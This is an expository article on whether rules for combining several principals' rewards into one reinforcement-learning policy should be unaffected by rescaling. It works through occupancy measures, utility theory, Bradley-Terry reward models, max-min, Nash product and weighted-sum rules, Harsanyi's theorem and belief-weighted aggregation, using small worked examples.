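# Scale invariance as a criterion for combining several principals' rewards in one learned policy

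## Several principals, one policy, and rewards with no common unit

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought more reward. Often one system has to serve several principals (the people, groups or institutions whose objectives it should further), each with a separate reward. A rule then has to combine these rewards into one way of behaving. Scale invariance requires that multiplying all of one principal's rewards by the same positive number does not change the behaviour the rule selects.

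Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, described a household in which the problem is easy to see. A home entertainment system senses which residents are in the room and picks a television programme for them, and every resident has a dial for rewarding it. One resident may hand out numbers twice as large as another's. Shelton held that this should not buy twice the control over the television, because the residents' numbers are not comparable in the first place. Shelton extended the point to any distortion of the returns that keeps their order, and expected residents who know that they are training the system to try all kinds of reward strategies. (The proposed remedy gave every resident an equal stock of votes over the system's behaviour.)

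A broader term, "reward-restructuring invariance", would cover any change to a reward that preserves the preferences it expresses. Rescaling is the central case, and researchers use the term "scale invariance".

### States, policies and returns

The standard model of such a system is a Markov decision process. At each step, the current state and the system's action determine the probabilities of the next state. In the household, the state might be who is in the room, and the action might be the choice of programme to show. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) extends the model to several principals, who share the states, actions and transition probabilities but have separate reward functions. Principal $i$'s reward function, $R_i(s,a)$, may reflect their values, priorities or beliefs. The return $V_i$ is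 the reward that principal $i$ can expect from a policy over time, usually calculated as a long-run average per step or as a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less.

Working with policies directly is awkward, because an action taken now changes which states come up later. The occupancy measure gets round this. It records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, written $d(s,a)$ and scaled so that the frequencies add up to one (with discounting, later visits count for less). The return is then a plain weighted average:

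$$V_i = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,R_i(s,a).$$

Suppose the system shows the news to one resident on 30% of all steps, and this resident's reward is 2 on those steps and 0 on all others. The return is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The return is linear in $d$, which accounts for all the complications of timing and consequence.

The entries in a table of frequencies must be non-negative and add up to one, and the flow must balance, which in the long-run case means that the system enters each state as often as it occupies it. These constraints are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a flat-sided body without dents or holes. Each point in it corresponds to a policy, found by dividing $d(s,a)$ by the total frequency of state $s$. A linear map takes a convex polytope to another convex polytope, so the set of achievable return vectors $(V_1, ..., V_n)$ is also convex.

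Luo and Pappas (2026) prove this for long-run averages in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*. They assume finitely many states and actions and a process that always settles into a single recurring set of states. The same geometry holds for discounted returns and for tasks with a fixed number of steps. For discounted returns, *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) builds the polytope from the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers tasks with a fixed number of steps.

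Because the set of achievable returns is convex, some policy can achieve any weighted average of two policies' returns. If one policy gives two principals returns of (4, 0) and another gives them (0, 2), some policy gives them (2, 1). Such compromises usually require randomisation, because the corners of the polytope come from deterministic policies and most of the points between them do not. The right probabilities aren't always obvious. Luo and Pappas work out the case of two deterministic policies that differ in a single state. Suppose the process spends 60% of its time in that state under the first policy and 20% under the second. To get returns halfway between theirs, the system should choose the first policy's action on 75% of visits to the state, because that action brings the process back three times as quickly and so takes up less time per visit.

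### Why a reward has no natural unit

Multiply every value of $R_i$ by 10, and every one of principal $i$'s returns grows tenfold. The policy that was best for this principal is still best, the worst is still worst, and nothing in between changes places. Adding a constant is just as harmless as long as it raises all the returns equally, which it does under the formula above because the frequencies add up to one. (In a task whose length depends on the policy, an undiscounted bonus on every step would favour policies that drag the task out, so there the condition has teeth.)

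We therefore cannot learn the constant by watching a principal act. Alamdari and colleagues explain that we can recover from a person's optimal behaviour some reward function that would produce it, but we cannot tell that function from its rescaled and shifted copies.

Even knowing which gambles a principal would accept does not settle the unit. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), those preferences maximise the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique only up to multiplication by a positive constant and addition of any constant.

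The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the result with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok therefore lies three quarters of the way up this person's scale. Utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff represent these preferences, and so do 1, 4 and 5. Two people may have exactly these preferences, lotteries included, even if one loves Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least, and their choices would not reveal the difference. An interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one principal gains or loses more than another, therefore needs some further assumption.

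The theorem also applies to policies, because a policy is a lottery over possible courses of events. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what unlimited data of various kinds could reveal about a reward function. Choices between lotteries over whole courses of events leave three things undetermined: the reward's positive scale, its values on transitions that can never occur, and a form of "potential shaping". Shaping adds reward for entering a state and subtracts reward for leaving it, so that the changes cancel along any path except for a term that depends on the starting state. When that term is the same for every starting state, all returns shift by the same amount. So in the sequential setting, returns can still be rescaled and shifted without changing any preference, and reward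 can also be moved between time steps.

### Where the numbers come from

Actual reward functions do contain definite numbers, of course, and each way of producing them has its own way of setting the scale.

A hand-written reward takes its units from whatever it measures. The simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) have standard reward functions that combine distances, positions and velocities. Recording a distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its term by 100, or by 10,000 if the term is squared. Shelton's examples include a lift scheduler that trades people served per minute against average waiting time, and a portfolio manager that weighs profit against risk. Someone has to choose the conversion rate between such quantities. Even a shared physical unit would not settle that rate, since two tenants who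 both count waiting time in minutes may differ in how much they mind a minute.

Even when everyone rates on the same scale from 0 to 100, people use it differently. Some compress the scale, others stretch it, and others start from a different baseline. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used data from 1,394 participants in PRISM, a public collection of people's judgements of chatbot responses, and modelled each person's scores as a slope times the output of a shared reward model, plus an offset. Fitting slopes and offsets for each person, and pulling the noisier estimates towards the average, cut the error in predicting held-out scores by 8.58% compared with using one slope and one offset for everyone.

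That is decent evidence that raters differ, but it concerns the zero point more than the unit. Raj found that most of the improvement came from the offsets and less from the slopes. A shallow slope is also ambiguous, because ratings would look compressed whether the rater avoids extreme scores, cares little about the differences, or has tastes that the shared reward model captures badly.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, so it faces the problem of the previous section directly. If the method assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, the data do not determine the scale of the reward, and the algorithm or its designer has to supply one. Many methods instead assume that the demonstrator makes mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake. Skalse and colleagues show that such a method recovers a definite scale if it starts from a fixed assumption about how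 error-prone the demonstrator is, so the scale comes from that assumption.

Something very similar happens with reward models fitted to pairwise choices, which are now a standard ingredient in training language models. An annotator sees two responses, X and Y, and picks the better one. The usual statistical model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, takes the probability of choosing X to be

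$$P(X \text{ over } Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(X) - r(Y))}},$$

where $r$ is the reward that the training procedure must estimate. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, this amounts to assuming that a random error of a particular shape disturbs each response's reward before the annotator picks the higher one. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which a difference in points stands for a probability of winning.

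Solving the formula for the reward gap gives $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is how often the annotator prefers X to Y. The gap is about 1.0 for an annotator who prefers X 73% of the time and about 2.9 for one who prefers it 95% of the time. Each gap is measured relative to the size of that annotator's random error, so the larger gap doesn't necessarily mean that the choice matters three times as much to the second annotator. That annotator may just be more consistent because they are better rested, more careful, or more familiar with the subject. Someone who always picks X, however slight the preference, would get an infinite gap if nothing in the fitting procedure limited the estimate.

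Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, make the ambiguity explicit by giving each annotator a consistency parameter $\beta$, so that the choice probability depends on $\beta \times (r(X) - r(Y))$. A value of 1 describes an ideal annotator and 0 someone who clicks at random. The data constrain only the product, so the two annotators above could share a reward gap of 2.9 and have consistencies of 1 and about 0.34. Doubling all the rewards and halving every $\beta$ would fit the data equally well, so they fix the scale by convention, normalising the rewards to a standard size.

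Their model can at least identify which workers are more consistent, because it assumes that all of them share one underlying reward. Principals with different objectives each have their own reward and their own consistency. Each principal's choices depend only on the product of the two, so there is one free constant per principal. Skalse and colleagues likewise stress that comparisons reveal the size of a reward only through the precise form of noise that the model assumes.

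Language-model training usually avoids the difficulty by pooling all annotators into a single reward, but this changes what a reward gap means. The 95% may now be the share of annotators who prefer X, so the gap would be large if nearly all of them preferred X, even only slightly.

The zero point of a learned reward is as arbitrary as its unit. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Partly for this reason, Christiano and colleagues normalised their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that items must be linked by comparisons for their rewards to be comparable. If annotators compare poems with poems and code with code but never a poem with a program, the data give no basis for comparing rewards across the two. Much the same problem arises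 with two principals, because no annotator ever chooses, from both points of view, between a gain for one and a gain for the other.

With a single principal, the choice of reward scale does little harm. It does matter in language-model training, where the objective usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight. But developers can adjust that weight to compensate. With two principals, the ratio between their reward scales may affect whom the policy favours.

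### A three-action example

The smallest case that shows the problem has one state, two principals and three actions. In the household, action A could be playing principal 1's favourite programme, B playing principal 2's favourite, and C playing one that both like reasonably well.

| Action | Return to principal 1 | Return to principal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

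The policy may mix the actions. With a single state, the occupancy measure is the three probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, and the returns are $V_1 = p_A + 0.6\,p_C$ and $V_2 = p_B + 0.6\,p_C$. The achievable pairs $(V_1, V_2)$ fill the triangle whose corners are the three rows of the table. Choosing A or B with equal probability gives (0.5, 0.5), which is worse for both principals than C. A policy is Pareto optimal when no other policy is better for one principal and at least as good for all the others. Here the Pareto optimal policies are the mixtures of A with C and of B with C, including each action on its own.

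The 0.6 in principal 2's column means that principal 2 is indifferent between C and a lottery with a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of A. The 0.6 in principal 1's column means the same with A and B exchanged. The 1 in each column only marks that principal's best action, so the matching entries for C do not show that the principals gain equally from it. Multiplying principal 2's rewards by ten would change the right-hand column to 0, 10 and 6 and make the triangle ten times as tall. Principal 2 would still rank the actions in the same order and accept the same lotteries, and the same policies would be Pareto optimal.

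## What scale invariance requires of an aggregation rule

An aggregation rule takes all the principals' rewards and the available policies and selects a policy, or several if they tie. Write $F(R_1, ..., R_n)$ for the set of policies it selects. The rule is scale-invariant if, for every principal $i$ and every number $c > 0$,

$$F(R_1, ..., c\,R_i, ..., R_n) = F(R_1, ..., R_i, ..., R_n).$$

It is enough to rescale one principal's rewards at a time, because repeating the step can give every principal its own factor. The factor must be positive, because a negative one would reverse the principal's preferences and zero would make the principal indifferent. The equation must also hold for all rewards and all sets of available policies. In the three-action example, the plain sum $V_1 + V_2$ selects C, and it still does if principal 2's rewards grow by 20%. But a large enough factor changes the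 selection, so the sum is not scale-invariant.

Scale invariance requires a rule to select the same policy when one principal's rewards are rescaled, though the value it maximises may change. For example, a rule that maximises the product $V_1 V_2$ selects C, whose product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Multiplying principal 2's rewards by ten raises C's product to 3.6, but it also multiplies every other policy's product by ten, so the rule still selects C. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) defines the property in the same way, requiring that the maximiser stay the same when one dimension of the reward changes scale.

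### Neighbouring requirements

Economists developed a family of such properties in social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) and the textbook chapter *Cardinal Welfarism* (Moulin, 2002) both define these properties for a collective ranking of all the options, so the properties require slightly more than an unchanged top choice.

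| What may change | New returns | Usual description in social choice |
|---|---|---|
| One factor, the same for all principals | $c\,V_i$ | Independence of common scale |
| A separate factor for each principal | $c_i V_i$ | Independence of individual scales |
| A separate constant for each principal | $V_i + b_i$ | Independence of individual zeros, or origins |
| A separate factor and constant for each | $c_i V_i + b_i$ | Cardinal, non-comparable utilities |
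| A separate increasing function for each | $\phi_i(V_i)$ | Ordinal, non-comparable utilities |

A common factor is the mildest of these changes. If all the residents' dials switch from points to tenths of a point, a weighted sum grows tenfold for every policy and selects the same one. The condition still has some bite. Moulin considers rules that apply one continuous increasing function to each person's positive utility and add up the results. Up to a constant multiplier, only three kinds of function pass: $V^p$, $\log V$ and $-V^{-q}$, with $p$ and $q$ positive. (Adding logarithms ranks policies exactly as the product does, and only this version also survives separate factors.)

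Adding 5 to all of principal 2's returns tests origin invariance. A sum passes because every policy's total rises by 5, which leaves their ranking unchanged. A product fails unless the zero point for measuring principal 2's gains also rises by 5. An affine-invariant rule must give the same result when scale and origin change together, so it must treat returns of 20, 30 and 26 for A, B and C exactly as it treats 0, 1 and 0.6.

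If a scale-invariant rule is also unaffected by adding the same constant to everyone's returns, then it is unaffected by adding a constant to one principal's returns alone, which makes it affine invariant. For example, start with returns $(V_1, V_2)$ and halve principal 2's, which gives $(V_1, V_2/2)$. Add 1 to both, double principal 2's, and subtract 1 from both. The result is $(V_1, V_2 + 1)$, and none of the four steps affects the rule. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove the general version for rules defined on every possible profile of utilities. A scale-invariant rule can therefore depend on individual origins only if shifting everyone's returns by the same amount can also change its result, which means the rule must treat some level of return as a meaningful zero.

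The last row of the table allows any change that keeps the numbers in order. For example, principal 2's reward for C could fall from 0.6 to 0.1. Principal 2 would still rank B first, C second and A last, but would now give up C for a lottery with an 11% chance of B and an 89% chance of A. This is a real change of preference, and an affine-invariant rule can respond to it. The product rule moves from C to an equal mixture of A and B. A rule that depends only on how each principal ranks the three actions must choose the same policy before and after the change. Shelton's remark that no order-preserving distortion of the returns should give a principal more control suggests the stronger requirement of invariance to all such changes.

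### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add extra reward to speed up learning in tasks with many steps, but this can teach the wrong behavior. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which a system that was supposed to learn to cycle to a goal learned to ride in circles instead, because the extra reward for staying balanced added up to more than the reward for arriving.

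Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that potential shaping cannot have this effect. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and each move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an additional

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and let one state have a potential of 10, with all others at zero. Entering that state earns 9. Leaving it one step later costs 10, which discounting turns into 9, so the detour gains nothing. The term left over at the end is $-\Phi(s_0)$, for the starting state $s_0$, and no policy can influence where it starts. Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from positive rescaling, any other change to the reward may make a worse policy look optimal unless we know more about the environment. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on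 MDPs*, relate these potentials to the ones in physics. The change in height over a walk similarly depends only on where the walk starts and ends.

With several principals, Mannion and colleagues prove that shaping each reward separately leaves the set of Pareto optimal policies unchanged. For an aggregation rule that depends only on discounted returns, then, shaping is just a change of origin. A sum passes the test. A product passes if its zero points shift along with the returns, or if the potential at the start is zero, in which case the returns do not change at all. (With long-run average returns and $\gamma = 1$, the shift vanishes anyway, because a bounded difference in potential gets spread over ever more steps.)

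Rules that combine rewards at each step behave differently from rules that combine returns. Mannion and colleagues describe one in common use, hypervolume scalarisation, which multiplies the objectives' rewards together at each step and then sums the products over time. It is scale-invariant, since scaling one reward scales every total by the same factor. But shaping can change its choice even when no return changes, because moving one principal's reward to another step means it is multiplied by a different reward from the other principal.

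### Maximising the return of the worst-off

The max-min rule, also called the egalitarian rule, selects the policy with the highest value of $\min(V_1, V_2)$. It might seem safe from people who report large numbers because it maximizes the value to whoever is worst off. In the three-action example, it selects C, which gives both principals 0.6.

Now multiply principal 2's rewards by 3. Action A gives (1, 0), B gives (0, 3) and C gives (0.6, 1.8). At C, principal 1 now appears to be much worse off, so the rule mixes in some of A until the two returns are equal. If $p$ is the probability of A and the rest goes to C, this happens when

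$$0.6 + 0.4\,p = 1.8\,(1 - p),$$

so $p = 6/11$, or about 55%. On paper, both principals get 0.82. In the original units, principal 2's return has dropped from 0.6 to 0.27. Exaggeration has hurt the exaggerator, and a factor of ten would make things worse still, with A at 84%.

Under max-min, a principal gains by understating its rewards rather than overstating them. If principal 2 divides all its rewards by 3, the rule selects B about 55% of the time and C otherwise, and principal 2's return rises to 0.82 in the original units. Multiplying all principals' rewards by the same factor doesn't change what max-min selects, so dividing principal 2's rewards by 3 has the same effect as tripling principal 1's.

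Moulin gives a similar case with a shared radio. Each listener likes exactly one of five stations, and a max-min manager gives each station airtime in inverse proportion to the lowest utility that any of its fans reports. If a station's only fan halves their reported utility, the station's airtime doubles relative to the other stations. Moulin states that, in general, a participant gains by shrinking their utility scale under max-min and by inflating it under a rule that maximizes the sum of utilities.

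Adding a constant to one principal's returns can also change what max-min selects. If principal 2's returns all rise by 1, action A gives (1, 1) and the rule selects it outright, which is the worst possible result for principal 2. Max-min's choice stays the same when a single increasing function is applied to everybody's returns, since this never changes who is worse off. But if the principals' returns are in separate units, who is worse off is undefined. Alamdari and colleagues fault both max-min and the Nash product for lacking affine invariance, but the product is sensitive only to added constants, while max-min is also sensitive to multiplying one principal's returns by a factor.

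### The case for requiring it

The main argument for scale invariance is that the unit of a reward expresses no preference and an aggregation rule should respond only to preferences, so the unit should not affect the choice. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem solidly supports the first premise. The second is a judgement about the purpose of collective choice, and someone who thinks a change of unit may be a change of stakes will reject it.

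If the argument for scale invariance works, it also establishes affine invariance, because the zero point of a reward reflects no preference either. It does not extend to other increasing transformations, since these can change which lotteries a principal would accept.

Skalse and colleagues treat data as sufficient for a given use of a reward function if any two reward functions that fit the data equally well lead to the same output. Choices between lotteries don't determine a reward function's scale, but one principal's optimal policy doesn't depend on that scale. Their analysis deals with a single reward, but the same test applies to several principals. If an aggregation rule is not scale-invariant, some sets of rewards fit everyone's choices perfectly yet lead to different policies, and more data of the same kind cannot determine which policy is right. Whoever runs the system then has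 to get the scale factors from another source. Alamdari and colleagues call affine-invariant methods "strongly preferred" for much the same reason.

Scale invariance also makes one kind of manipulation useless. Scaling all of one's reported rewards up or down is about the easiest way to misreport them, but it doesn't change the outcome under a scale-invariant rule. Moulin considers this a considerable advantage when utilities measure subjective tastes, which nobody else can check.

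However, scale invariance only stops a principal from gaining by rescaling all its rewards, and a principal can still gain by misreporting their relative values. Suppose the rule maximises the product of the principals' returns, and principal 2 reports a reward of 0.45 for C instead of the true 0.6, while reporting A and B truthfully. The rule then gives B a probability of 1/11 and C the rest, and principal 2's true return rises from 0.6 to about 0.64. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) learns separate rewards for several parties from their comparisons and assumes honest feedback. It acknowledges a later analysis by Kleine Buening and colleagues, which found that procedures of this kind, including its own, can reward dishonest answers.

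Shelton's claim that no resident could do better by "lying" about the true reward seems too strong. His reason is that the algorithm gives each resident the best possible votes in response to everyone else's. But an equilibrium rules out gains only while the other residents' votes stay fixed, and a false reward would change those votes too.

The last argument is that scale invariance is convenient. Fan and colleagues imagine a delivery company whose learning system neglects some locations. The engineers raise the reward for deliveries there, and the system starts neglecting others. With a scale-invariant rule, nobody has to adjust the relative sizes of the rewards by hand. This argument doesn't depend on any view about interpersonal comparison, since even someone who believes that the right conversion rates exist may not know them. It is also the most modest of the arguments, because it gives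 a reason to avoid tuning but no reason to think the resulting policy is good.

A scale-invariant rule can be grossly unfair. Consider a dictatorship of principal 1, a rule that maximises only $V_1$. Rescaling principal 1's rewards does not change which policy is best for principal 1, and principal 2's rewards play no part. This rule selects A in the three-action example and passes every test in the table and the shaping test.

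We need a separate requirement to exclude the dictatorship. D'Aspremont and Gevers use anonymity, under which the choice must stay the same when individuals exchange their utility functions. The dictatorship fails this requirement because exchanging the two principals' rewards moves its choice from A to B. Anonymity and affine invariance together still do not guarantee a sensible policy. A rule that tosses a fair coin to decide which principal gets their favourite action satisfies both, but it gives each principal an expected reward of 0.5, when C would give each of them 0.6.

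## Why a weighted sum depends on the units of its terms

The usual way to combine rewards is to fix a weight for each principal, add up the weighted returns and choose the policy with the highest total. Suppose both weights are 1 in the three-action example and principal 2's rewards grow by a factor of $k$. The total is then 1 for A, $k$ for B and $0.6 + 0.6k$ for C.

| Factor $k$ | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Selected action |
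|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | C |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | B |

C beats A when $0.6k$ exceeds 0.4, and B beats C when $0.4k$ exceeds 0.6. So A has the highest sum when $k$ is below 2/3, C when it is between 2/3 and 1.5, and B when it is above 1.5. At each border, two actions tie, as do all mixtures of them. Alamdari and colleagues object to the plain sum because doubling one reward may change the policy. Here, doubling principal 2's rewards leads to B, principal 2's favourite action, and halving them leads to A, principal 1's favourite, although nobody's preferences have changed.

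### A weight is an exchange rate

The algebra takes one line:

$$w_1 V_1 + w_2\,(k V_2) = w_1 V_1 + (k\,w_2)\,V_2.$$

Multiplying a reward by $k$ has the same effect on the weighted sum as multiplying its weight by $k$. If principal 2 starts counting in tenths of a point, its rewards become ten times larger, and $w_2$ has to fall to a tenth of its old value to keep the policy the same. Only the ratio of the weights affects the choice, and its unit is points of principal 1's reward per point of principal 2's. With weights of 1 and 2, the system will give up as much as two points of $V_1$ for one point of $V_2$. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone fixes the units, just as 100 dollars and 100 yen have no meaningful sum without an exchange rate.

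The same equivalence affects *RVPO* (2026), a training method that scores a language model's answers against a list of yes-or-no criteria and multiplies each score by a priority, such as 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. The method then normalises every criterion's scores to a common spread, which cancels the priorities along with the scales. The priorities affect training only if the developer applies them after the normalisation.

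We can also see the effect if we plot $V_1$ horizontally and $V_2$ vertically, in the original units. Points with the same total $V_1 + kV_2$ lie on a straight line with slope $-1/k$. To maximise the total, we slide this line up and to the right until it is about to leave the triangle of achievable returns. The last point it touches is the selected policy. The Pareto frontier has two edges, one from A to C with a slope of −1.5 and one from C to B with a slope of −2/3. When $k$ is 1, the line has a slope of −1, which is between these two slopes, so the selected policy is C. A larger $k$ flattens the line, and once it is flatter than the edge from C to B, the selected policy becomes B. A small enough $k$ makes the line steeper than the edge from A to C, and the selected policy becomes A.

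No value of $k$ makes an equal mixture of B and C the only winner. At $k = 1.5$, it ties with B, C and every other mixture of the two. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that weights therefore pick out a whole face of the set of achievable returns, and suggests altering the utilities slightly so that the frontier curves. In problems with many states, the frontier can have many short edges, so the jumps are smaller, but a modest change of scale is more likely to cause one.

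### What a weighted sum has going for it

Because every return is linear in the occupancy measure, $w_1 V_1 + w_2 V_2$ is the return of a single reward, $w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2$. A developer can add the weighted rewards at each step and train on the sum with any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. Some deterministic policy will be optimal, so the system doesn't need to randomise. The weights also make the trade-offs explicit, so anyone who knows the units can work out the exchange rate between the rewards and dispute it.

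Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that if the system can choose at random between policies at the start, every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum, so using a weighted sum does not rule any of them out. The converse holds if every weight is positive. With all the weight on principal 1, two policies might tie even though one of them is better for principal 2. A developer can therefore try many weights and look at the resulting policies before choosing. *DVAO* (2026) does this for mathematical reasoning, moving the weight on accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9 and giving the remainder to brevity. If the sweep covers every ratio of weights, the scales of the rewards affect only which weights go with which policy, not which policies turn up. But someone still has to pick a policy, and sweeps can work less well in practice than in theory. The fixed-weight methods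 in the *DVAO* experiment levelled off early or behaved erratically.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that fixed weights provably miss parts of the frontier when it is not convex, and that this matters for language models. This is consistent with Critch and Russell, because a single network may be unable to reproduce a random choice between two others. The returns that single networks can achieve therefore need not form a convex set.

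### Harsanyi's theorem

The best theoretical argument for a weighted sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The argument derives the sum from premises about preferences between lotteries. Every individual's preferences obey expected-utility theory, and so do the group's. The group also respects unanimity: if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if someone also finds it better, the group does too. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Harsanyi's original version required only that the group be indifferent between two lotteries when everyone is, which allows zero or negative weights.

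Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why with two people who are sharing out fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most, with a utility of 1, and coconuts least, with a utility of 0. Say that an apple is worth 0.7 to Ann and a strawberry 0.4 to Bob. Write $W(x, y)$ for the group's utility when Ann's is $x$ and Bob's is $y$, and set $W(0,0) = 0$ and $W(1,1) = 1$. Now compare two coin tosses:

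| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss X | Apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob | Coconuts for both |
| Toss Y | Apple for Ann, coconut for Bob | Coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob |

Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut under either toss, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent, so the group must be indifferent as well:

$$\tfrac12 W(0.7, 0.4) + \tfrac12 W(0, 0) = \tfrac12 W(0.7, 0) + \tfrac12 W(0, 0.4).$$

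Since $W(0,0)$ is zero, $W(0.7, 0.4)$ equals $W(0.7, 0) + W(0, 0.4)$. If Bob has a coconut either way, he is unaffected by whether Ann gets an apple or a 70% chance of a banana. Ann is indifferent between the two, so the group must value the apple at $0.7\,W(1,0)$. By the same reasoning, Bob's strawberry is worth $0.4\,W(0,1)$. The group's utility is therefore $0.7\,W(1,0) + 0.4\,W(0,1)$, where $W(1,0)$ is Ann's weight and $W(0,1)$ is Bob's.

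Someone who cares about equality may reject the step with the coins. Toss X gives either both people or neither of them something they like, while toss Y always leaves one of them with a coconut. If that difference matters to the group, it should prefer X even though Ann and Bob don't care which toss they get.

Other gaps are easier to close. The sketch assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob, but no action in the three-action example gives both principals 1. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, which led later writers to supply other proofs. Some of these don't require every pairing to be possible, though the weights may then not be unique. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the group's utility stays close to a weighted sum when violations of unanimity are small. *Consistent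 Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) applies the theorem to policies, where it requires the same weights in every state.

But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the proof, Ann's weight is $W(1,0)$, the value that the group places on an outcome in which Ann gets her favourite fruit and Bob gets his least favourite. The premises don't determine this value. In the three-action example, A, B and C are all Pareto optimal, so unanimity doesn't rule any of them out, and each maximises a weighted sum for some choice of weights.

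A sum with equal weights still depends on the units of its terms. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that a theorem of this kind could guarantee equal weights only if the scale of each utility function were meaningful. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that because the unit is arbitrary, we can turn any weighted sum into an unweighted one by rescaling the utilities. They do get a common scale from a principle of impartiality, by which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. That principle makes sense only if we can compare levels of well-being between people.

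Even a common scale may not measure what we want to add up. Amartya Sen objected that utilities derived from lotteries need not be proportional to well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, for example, five units each for Ann and Bob give a total utility of about 4.5, while ten for Ann and none for Bob give about 3.2, although total well-being is the same. Maximising the sum of utilities would then favour the worse off, which is not what classical utilitarians intended.

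Harsanyi's theorem is about a group whose preferences are already settled. If Bob's utilities double, his weight halves and the group's preferences stay put. The trouble in the three-action example came from holding the weights fixed while a scale changed. (A rule could recompute its weights from each new set of rewards and so combine Harsanyi's premises with scale invariance, at the cost of other requirements.)

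### Principals with different beliefs

The theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions this condition in a footnote while describing how alignment researchers use Harsanyi to justify maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities. Critch and Russell show how important the condition is.

In their example, a robot is about to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, based on their own beliefs.

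No robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities can carry out this plan. Alice gets everything if her share of the total weight is above 2/3, Bob gets everything if it is below 1/3, and in between they split the cake. The colour can matter only at exactly 1/3 or 2/3, where the robot could use it to break ties, but even then one of the two would expect at most 20. So when beliefs differ, maximising a fixed weighted sum in this way can be worse for everyone, judged in advance, than some other policy.

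Fixed weights do work if the robot applies them to what Alice and Bob each expected before the cake arrived, using their own probabilities. Critch and Russell prove that this makes the weights shift as observations come in:

$$\text{current weight of principal } i \;\propto\; w_i \times P_i(\text{observations so far}),$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that principal $i$ gave to those observations, taking the robot's actions as given. With equal initial weights, a red cake changes the weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving her the cake then scores 27, against 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it to Bob. The effect is to settle a bet, so that whoever predicted better gets more say over what happens next. The result assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thought that Bob had seen something she hadn't, she would want to revise her own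 probabilities first.

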